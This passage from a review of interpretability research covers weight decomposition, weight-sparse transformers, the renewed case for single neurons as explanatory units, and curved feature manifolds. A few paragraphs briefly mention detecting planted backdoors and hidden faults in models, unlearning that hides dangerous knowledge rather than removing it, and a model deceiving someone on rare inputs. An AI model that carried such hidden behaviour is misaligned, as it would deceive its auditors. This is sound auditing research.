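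Some rank-one subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, so polysemanticity can occur in the weights too. To discourage this, VPD also adds a penalty that is higher for one subcomponent needed on half of all tokens than for two together that are each needed on a quarter.

The researchers split the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, each token needed 205 of them. Based on their dimensions, the subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. Training them took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, but each step required running the model several times.

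Bushnaq and colleagues report faithfulness as the share of the model's training run after which it had reached the same loss:

| What runs in place of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

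Keeping 12 percent while replacing every layer at once is a good result, since OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 kept about 10 percent while replacing a single layer. But the two models are very different in size and may not have been equally efficient to train. The 27 percent result is less impressive because most of the unimportant subcomponents are still partly on. An explanation that uses only the 205 pieces keeps 12 percent.

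The results are worse with the adversary. After 20 steps of its search, the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so weakening supposedly unimportant pieces in certain ways can make the model much worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, since an adversary can always add up harmless traces of interference until they matter. They think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough.

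This affects how large a circuit looks. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. A search that simply switched off everything outside the circuit found 14 subcomponents that were enough for the right answer. That circuit failed completely against the adversary, and a search that included the adversary kept 158. Removing the circuit's layer 1 attention outputs from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015, although removing them had made no difference under the simple test.

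### Against dictionaries

The activation-based method closest to VPD is the transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to imitate a feed-forward layer rather than reconstruct its activations. With the same number of active units, VPD raised the model's loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way did.

That comparison favours VPD, which trains on the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones raised the loss by about 0.2, against 0.4 for VPD. However, transcoders trained to work from the original model's activations raised it by about 3 when each had to work from the output of the transcoders before it. They had kept the loss low under one set of conditions without copying what each layer does. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings.

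VPD also seems to avoid the splitting that affects dictionaries. When the number of available subcomponents varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their available entries.

The results were much less favourable when the researchers matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from a training run with a different random seed. The directions that subcomponents read and write had average similarities of only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. VPD therefore finds a stable number of parts, but the parts themselves differ between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, Adam Shai's doubt about what makes weights more fundamental than activations still stands.

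As a practical test, the researchers rewrote one subcomponent's output direction so that the model completed emoticons such as ":)" as surprised faces, ":o". Fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers had picked a favourable case, so this is at best a sign that such edits could help when there is little training data.

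### Larger models

Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model VPD decomposed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tried VPD on single matrices from larger models. A language model was given four passages that activated a component and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. With VPD's components, the language model was right 37 percent of the time for GPT-2 small, 20 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 22 percent for Qwen3 8B.

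The paper's own method, ASPD, scored 68, 62 and 57 percent. It jointly trains a set of rank-one weight pieces and a dictionary on the residual stream, and each dictionary entry switches one piece on or off. The pieces are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. Removing selected pieces from the Qwen matrix changed a chosen feature, relative to other features, 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

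VPD needs careful tuning, and here the developers of a competing method ran it on 2 billion tokens, so its scores may understate what it can do. ASPD also lacks much of what distinguished the approach. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's loss terms for matching the original weights and for robustness to arbitrary ablations, after finding that these terms had mixed or negative effects. They describe transcoders as a special case of their framework. Since the dictionary determines when each weight piece is on, any gaps in its entries carry over to the pieces. Cao and colleagues have decomposed all the matrices together only in GPT-2 small, into 442,368 components.

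Parameter decomposition therefore supports the first diagnosis only in part. Its conditions are closer to what one would want from a network's real parts, and VPD has approximately met them in one small model. The version that works on an 8-billion-parameter model decomposes one matrix at a time and uses weaker conditions. Better engineering might close this gap but would not explain why two runs find different parts.

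### Training networks with few connections

Another way to get clean units is to change the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A network with so few connections per neuron can't easily spread a concept across many neurons, so the units can be ordinary neurons and individual channels of the attention heads and residual stream.

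They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss. Removing just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

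In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Its main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might have found it by reading the weights alone.

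Researchers used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake the model would make. One head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to call for two closing brackets. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and both it and dense models of similar ability did. This is strong evidence that the explanation is right, because the researchers worked out the failure from the circuit before they looked for it. The account leaves out 59 units that they considered less important, and each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day's work.

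Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task first. They removed a weight, had a language model write a rule for when it mattered, and restored the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance on new text. About 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10 percent in another sparse model reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparsity clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation of this kind.

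### The price of a clean network

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier dictionary example, a sparse model would have 26 to 41 percent more reducible loss than a dense model trained with the same compute. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its ability and its circuits. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect such models ever to be as capable as frontier models. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

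*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes sparse models with about 416 million total parameters, trained to predict proof steps in the language Lean. At most 90 percent of their weights are zero, so they are much less sparse than OpenAI's models, in which 99.9 percent are zero.

A sparse model could still be useful if it explained a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" before every attention and feed-forward block that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed one channel they understood in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, predicting a colon or a new line. Both were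 simple tasks in a four-layer model, and the researchers chose the channels by hand.

Removing weights from an already trained model would take much less compute, but it doesn't seem to produce the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports on a vision transformer from which researchers removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights. Its circuits then contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, which is roughly what removing weights evenly would achieve. The circuits made up no smaller a share of the remaining weights than they had of the original ones.

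Further training can reorganise a model more thoroughly, but the result is partly a different model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 to use sparser attention, and its new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only 40 to 50 percent. This isn't a problem for people who plan to use the sparse model itself, but anyone who wants to explain the original model has to check each circuit against the original, as Gao and colleagues did with their two channels.

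## The return to single neurons

The neurons in OpenAI's sparse models are fairly easy to interpret, but such models take far too much compute to replace ordinary ones. In November 2025, the same month OpenAI's work appeared, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that neurons in an ordinary language model already form small, faithful circuits. Over the following year, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and two at Anthropic came to think that the field had given up on neurons too early.

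### Small circuits in an ordinary model

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder versions, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers took 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in score between the two verb forms. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, held the rest at their average activations and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

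They gave each circuit $C$ two scores, with $m$ for the gap between the verb forms:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model, $\bar{C}$ is every neuron outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ means that all neurons stay at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every neuron at its average, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for everything else. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Completeness matters because the rest of the network could also do the task, even if the circuit does it perfectly.

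About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both. The researchers counted the same neuron at two tokens as two of the 200. Circuits of dictionary features were no sparser, even though the researchers let them include the dictionary's whole reconstruction error. Neurons have no such error because they are part of the model itself.

Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two technical choices. The first was where to measure. Earlier work had usually taken the output of the feed-forward layer as its "neuron" baseline, but by that point the down projection has mixed the activations of all the layer's neurons into each of the 4,096 numbers in the stream. Measuring the activations just before the down projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

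The other choice was how to estimate a neuron's importance without ablating every neuron in turn. The researchers used a method called RelP:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\mathrm{lin}}}{\partial v}$$

The first factor is the difference between neuron $v$'s activations on the two sentences of a pair. The second is the slope of $m$ in a copy of the model where RelP has replaced the nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same values on that input. For example, Swish returns −0.28 for a gate input of −1.2. The curve is almost flat there, so multiplying the input by the ordinary slope gives only −0.02, which makes the gate seem not to matter. RelP treats Swish as multiplication by a fixed 0.23, which gives the full −0.28. RelP needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for the usual method in these tests.

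Since the model was the same throughout, part of the neurons' bad reputation must have come from how researchers measured them.

However, the scores overstate how much these circuits do. The averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, and the attention heads keep running, so the 200 neurons only have to supply what distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80 percent faithfulness.

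They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An earlier Anthropic study had used a trained dictionary to trace this question through a different model, and found separate steps for Texas and Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups Anthropic had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number they chose between −4 and 4, the model's top answer changed for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

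Hand-picking 23 of 257 neurons makes it easy to choose ones that fit a neat explanation. In a more systematic test on 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Rereading the car and the cat

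Transluce's results show that neurons can be useful units, which is compatible with a lot of superposition. In an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata went much further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for what researchers had seen in real networks.

In the car circuit from *Zoom In*, a car signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network had stored the car there, a later part of it should combine those neurons to recover the car. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that nothing does. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one. The cat-and-car neuron also has a new interpretation, which is that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. MIT Technology Review described this interpretation in "We were looking at it wrong", which *Media Monitor* (2026)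 summarises.

This removes the field's best-known examples, but not the mathematical argument for superposition, which never depended on them. It also doesn't explain why small combinations of neurons in the Pythia models sometimes represented a concept more cleanly than any single neuron.

Cammarata's experiment on InceptionV1 is better evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. On this account, problems with the architecture had made the late layers overflow, and weak tools made them seem even harder to interpret.

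Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network should put more unrelated concepts into each neuron. The smaller versions had coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This counts against superposition in image classifiers. However, a classifier with a fixed set of labels benefits less than a language model from storing millions of very rare facts, and the toy models predicted the most superposition for rare features.

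Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", the tendency of a neuron to grow offshoots during training. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron would look polysemantic to someone who hadn't watched it during training and seen how each meaning led to the next.

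An analyst who knows one of a neuron's meanings can look for the rest among related concepts if the meanings grow out of each other, but learns almost nothing about the rest if networks combine concepts merely because they rarely occur together. However, almost any two concepts are linked by some chain of associations, so an analyst who looks only at trained neurons could nearly always find a connection. The "iy" example is convincing because of its training history, and the idea that meanings grow out of each other will be hard to refute unless researchers check the training history, or the weights, of many more neurons.

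### What the 90 percent figure measures

The two signs of a gated neuron's activation often mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign separately as a "pole". The essay's most quoted number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

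Cammarata says these figures depend on where one sets the thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so whether it represents one concept depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on whether ships and steam engines count as one concept. Some of the neuron's activations came just before the word "boat" but seemed unrelated because the auditing tool looked only at the preceding text. In small samples of strong activations alone, the share of poles that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97 percent. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, and included one because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

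The contrast with the 1.7 percent that OpenAI found in GPT-2 in 2023 is therefore hard to interpret. The models are newer and have gated neurons, the systems that describe neurons are much better, and the standard for a good neuron has changed. Any of these could account for much of the difference. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let networks fit in more features while keeping activations sparse, which would mean that neurons themselves have become cleaner.

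Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so even an unexplained share of 2 to 4 percent is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. Cammarata was a co-author. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They asked how many neurons matter on a given token, how many different things a neuron does, and whether a short description can predict its behaviour.

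For the first question, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, which they consider modest. By the conversion used in the dictionary example, this is equivalent to losing between 44 and 68 percent of the training compute. That is much better than the 90 percent lost with OpenAI's dictionary at a single layer of GPT-4, although the neuron test keeps many units and leaves each layer's always-on shared expert untouched.

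To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it each time it activated and which later ones used its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by role is a reasonable answer to the old complaint that single neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because the network can process two passages the same way even when they look different to a reader. The researchers also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

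For the third question, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which had to pass several tests. In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Its predictions were correct 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Random text makes the judge's task fairly easy. A judge given the explanation "mentions of Colorado" can rule out a recipe or a football report without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Even 95 percent accuracy can give poor predictions for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of active passages and 5 percent of inactive ones. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so the neuron would be active in fewer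 than 2 percent of the flagged passages.

The simulation test is more demanding. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers then compare the damage from switching the neuron off with the damage that remains when the predicted activations replace the real ones. If switching the neuron off raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and at most 0.08 of that rise can be undone, then recovering 73 percent of that 0.08 would lower the loss by 0.058, to about 2.042. Tigges and colleagues report a recovery of 73 percent. A description can pass this test only if it specifies roughly how active the neuron is as well as when, and errors count for more where the network relies on the neuron. This test provides the paper's best evidence that the descriptions capture something the network uses.

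In the last test, a model used the description to write new text intended to activate the neuron. These passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Because the passages were written after the description, success means that the description generalises beyond its examples. The test does not rule out triggers that the description omits, which would matter more to someone looking for hidden behaviour.

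All these results hold best for strong activations. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above their own 97th percentile or below their 3rd, and the descriptions were also most precise in those ranges.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) addressed three objections to using neurons as units of explanation: that a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that a network represents a concept differently from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They looked mainly at a neuron's output vector. Because this vector is fixed, a neuron can respond to very different texts and still make the same contribution each time.

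One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream in two unrelated contexts. In questions about password-cracking software, it does so for the tool John the Ripper, and in questions about who wrote the Gospels, it does so for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity if we consider only when it is active, and an automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

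Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the Jacobian lens to read output vectors in words. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test is much easier to pass than the one neurons failed in 2023, because a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would pass if its output vector stood for one thing. The new criterion seems better for tracing a computation, since later layers receive only what a neuron adds. But anyone who wants to know when the neuron will be active still has to describe all of its inputs.

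To address the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This would make circuits much easier to read, because an analyst wouldn't need a separate dictionary for each layer.

The objection about facts held up better. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap call facts distributed but readable. That seems fair, though it also means that an analyst can't locate a fact from a list of individual neuron labels without knowing which neurons work together.

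In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and the words their output vectors made more likely. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

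Neurons are worse than trained classifiers at detection, as dictionary features were. But they need no extra training, so they could be useful to someone who has a description of a harm but no labelled examples of it yet.

Neurons have another advantage when developers train a model further, because an analyst can compare each neuron before and after. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that other researchers had given backdoors or other hidden faults, and the comparison helped an auditor find the faults. They also studied "unlearning", or training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This kind of comparison is harder with dictionaries, since two dictionaries trained on the same model can have different entries.

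### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. On 28 November, inneratom-ai published the study of 23 open models that found that larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The table shows the four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token. The third column is calculated from the sizes.

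| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Despite its title, *LLMs are not already clean* counts neurons without examining what they mean. Each of the 286,000 neurons active on one token could have a single clear job. The number also grows more slowly than the model in every family. The study does show how much there is to explain, since 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs that might interact.

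Different tests help explain the gap between 286,000 neurons and Transluce's 200. Transluce's circuit only had to produce a preference for one verb form over another, with everything else held at its average for that kind of sentence. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on text in general, with all other neurons set to zero.

inneratom-ai also questioned how much of the neatness comes from the neurons themselves. Expert neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens. But the router has already sorted the tokens, so each expert sees only some of them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from the sorting.

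Goodfire's model was not one of the two, and its router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not carry over. But the recount of Goodfire's sparsity figure applies to it directly. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss, so the model is still sparse by this count.

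inneratom-ai asked Goodfire for corrections and plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim. An independent check would be welcome, because Cammarata and colleagues at the same company produced both that figure and the tests of the descriptions. The company also has a commercial stake in how people receive the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

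### How other researchers responded

Some researchers greeted the essay as a historic event, but others were much less enthusiastic. MIT Technology Review quoted three of the latter, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who had commented on a draft of the Transluce paper, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. He was responding to the October essay, before the companion paper supplied its tests. His criticism about the underlying problems still applies, since a labelled neuron is only the start of an explanation.

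Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, because Cammarata estimated the share of neurons that have a main job someone could name, while Hilton was talking about how much of the computation anyone has explained. Someone could name the main job of most neurons and still have little idea how the model computes its output. Only Hilton's figure bears on coverage.

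Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. For example, an analyst can read the *Titanic* neuron's strong activations at a glance, but can make sense of the weak ones only by accepting a rather loose theme of ships, voyages and steam.

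In the MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far and that the result was not a full solution. Cammarata also said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work in both Goodfire pieces but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods apply to models whose architecture is secret. The post adds that one original purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour. Such behaviour may appear only on inputs unlike those that researchers collect, and a neuron description that works on ordinary text may not hold for those inputs.

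### What follows if neurons are good enough

If these results hold up, the first diagnosis is much weaker for the feed-forward layers. Researchers would already have a fixed list of units, with no reconstruction error and no variation between training runs on the same model. The list is also fairly short. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles, about nine times as many units as OpenAI described in GPT-2 in 2023. By contrast, covering very rare concepts in Sonnet would have taken about a billion dictionary entries for a single layer. Describing every neuron in a large model seems to require more agents and compute, which fits the second diagnosis.

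One reason for doubt is that the weak activations could add up. Suppose that each of the 3,776 neurons Goodfire switched off in a layer contributes one-twentieth as much as each of the 320 it kept. If all the contributions point in unrelated directions, the sum of the weak ones is a vector about 17 percent as long as the sum of the strong ones, and dropping them does little harm. But if the weak contributions line up while the strong ones are still unrelated, the weak sum is more than ten times as long as the strong one. The small rise in loss shows that this rarely happens on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about unusual inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues used their adversary for weight components to show that parts which are harmless on average can do great damage in the wrong combination.

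An average loss can also hide rare failures. If a model depends on weak activations in one passage out of 10,000, removing them will hardly change the average, even if that is the passage in which the model deceives someone. Similarly, a description that covers nearly all of a neuron's influence may leave out a rare mode, such as the tornado.

Combinations of neurons are the more serious difficulty. The "John" neuron makes the same contribution for the password cracker and the evangelist, so whatever distinguishes the two must be elsewhere in the stream. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons, and Transluce's circuit for a simple choice between two verb forms had about 100,000 connections. In such cases, an analyst could label every neuron accurately and still be unable to say what the model knows, because the information lies in how the neurons act together. There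 are far too many possible groups to search, so researchers would need a principled way to group neurons, which raises the question of units again at a higher level.

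## Units that are not single neurons or directions

Neurons and dictionary features each have a fixed direction, and only their strength changes from one input to the next. Some researchers think many of a network's parts have more structure than this, so a list of directions will describe them badly however long it is. They have proposed three other kinds of unit: curves and other shapes in activation space, pairings of an item with its position, and variables in an algorithm the network may be carrying out.

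### Days on a circle and characters on a curve

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes the standard example of a unit that is a shape. When researchers project a language model's activations for the seven days of the week onto a suitable plane, the days form a heptagon in calendar order. Neither axis means much alone, and identifying a day requires its position on both. In Mistral 7B, an open model, adding "very early" moved a day slightly towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after.

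The circular arrangement of the points doesn't show how the model uses them. The model could compute "two days after" by rotating two-sevenths of a turn, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study in which Llama handled cycles like the days of the week with ordinary base-10 addition.

There is much better evidence that a model computes with a curve when it counts characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out how long the current line is, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. In one test, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. Adding a space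 and "tin" would bring it to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, and the model correctly started a new line.

The researchers averaged the model's residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 percent of their variance. Deleting those dimensions in an early layer hurt the model's predictions much more where the next token was a line break than elsewhere. Replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

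A count represented along a curve has an advantage over one represented along a straight line, because attention compares tokens with a dot product. If the count and the line width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, giving 42 × 50 = 2,100 near the end of a 50-character line and 42 × 100 = 4,200 in the middle of a 100-character line. A high value would therefore not mean that the end is near. If each character is instead worth 2° around a circle, the count of 42 lies at 84° and the width of 50 at 100°. A head that rotates the count by 10° compares 94° with 100° and gets cos 6° = 0.99. For a width of 100, at 200°, it gets cos 106° = −0.28. The result peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width.

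Gurnee and colleagues found a head that works much like this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a matching width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's query and key matrices raised the similarity to nearly 1 for counts just below the width. Other heads use other offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The real curve also has more bends than a circle, which helps separate neighbouring counts.

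The researchers then used this account to make the model fail. They noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the test passage, without changing the line's length, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or separators. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers knew what the heads did before they designed the test.

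### What a dictionary does to a curve

Ten dictionary features covered the same curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from about 45 to 65, and so on, so that two were active for most counts. Together they traced the curve closely, with small kinks. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to work without a dictionary, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The dictionary helped them find what to look for, but its description was needlessly complicated. They call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

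The sparsity penalty explains why a dictionary splits a curve into many entries. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Four entries, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, can rebuild every point exactly. A point halfway between two of them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. With eight entries, the total for a halfway point is 1.08, and with sixteen it is 1.02. Each doubling lowers the penalty, although the circle still has only two dimensions and the new entries add no information.

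*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found this effect in dictionaries trained on a circle and warns that using entries for finer pieces may leave fewer for rarer features. If so, a larger dictionary can look like steady progress even though much of its extra capacity goes into dividing shapes that a smaller one already covered.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B, using shapes for years, temperatures, colours and other concepts. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of entries spans the whole shape, with no more entries than the shape has dimensions. At the other extreme, each entry covers its own part of the shape. The five types of dictionary they trained fell in between. Many overlapping entries shared each shape, and adding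 entries kept improving the reconstruction well past the number that should have been enough. In the shape for years, some entries responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several known failures of dictionaries. Entries may differ between training runs because each run cuts the same curve in different places. Steering with one entry pushes an activation off the curve rather than along it. They conclude that shapes should be the basic units of interpretability.

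Finding the shapes is harder because entries that cover the same curve needn't point in similar directions, so comparing directions doesn't group them. Grouping entries by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better. This method recovered the shapes for temperature and colour and found an unexpected one for measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call it unreliable and a workaround until someone builds a tool that looks for shapes directly.

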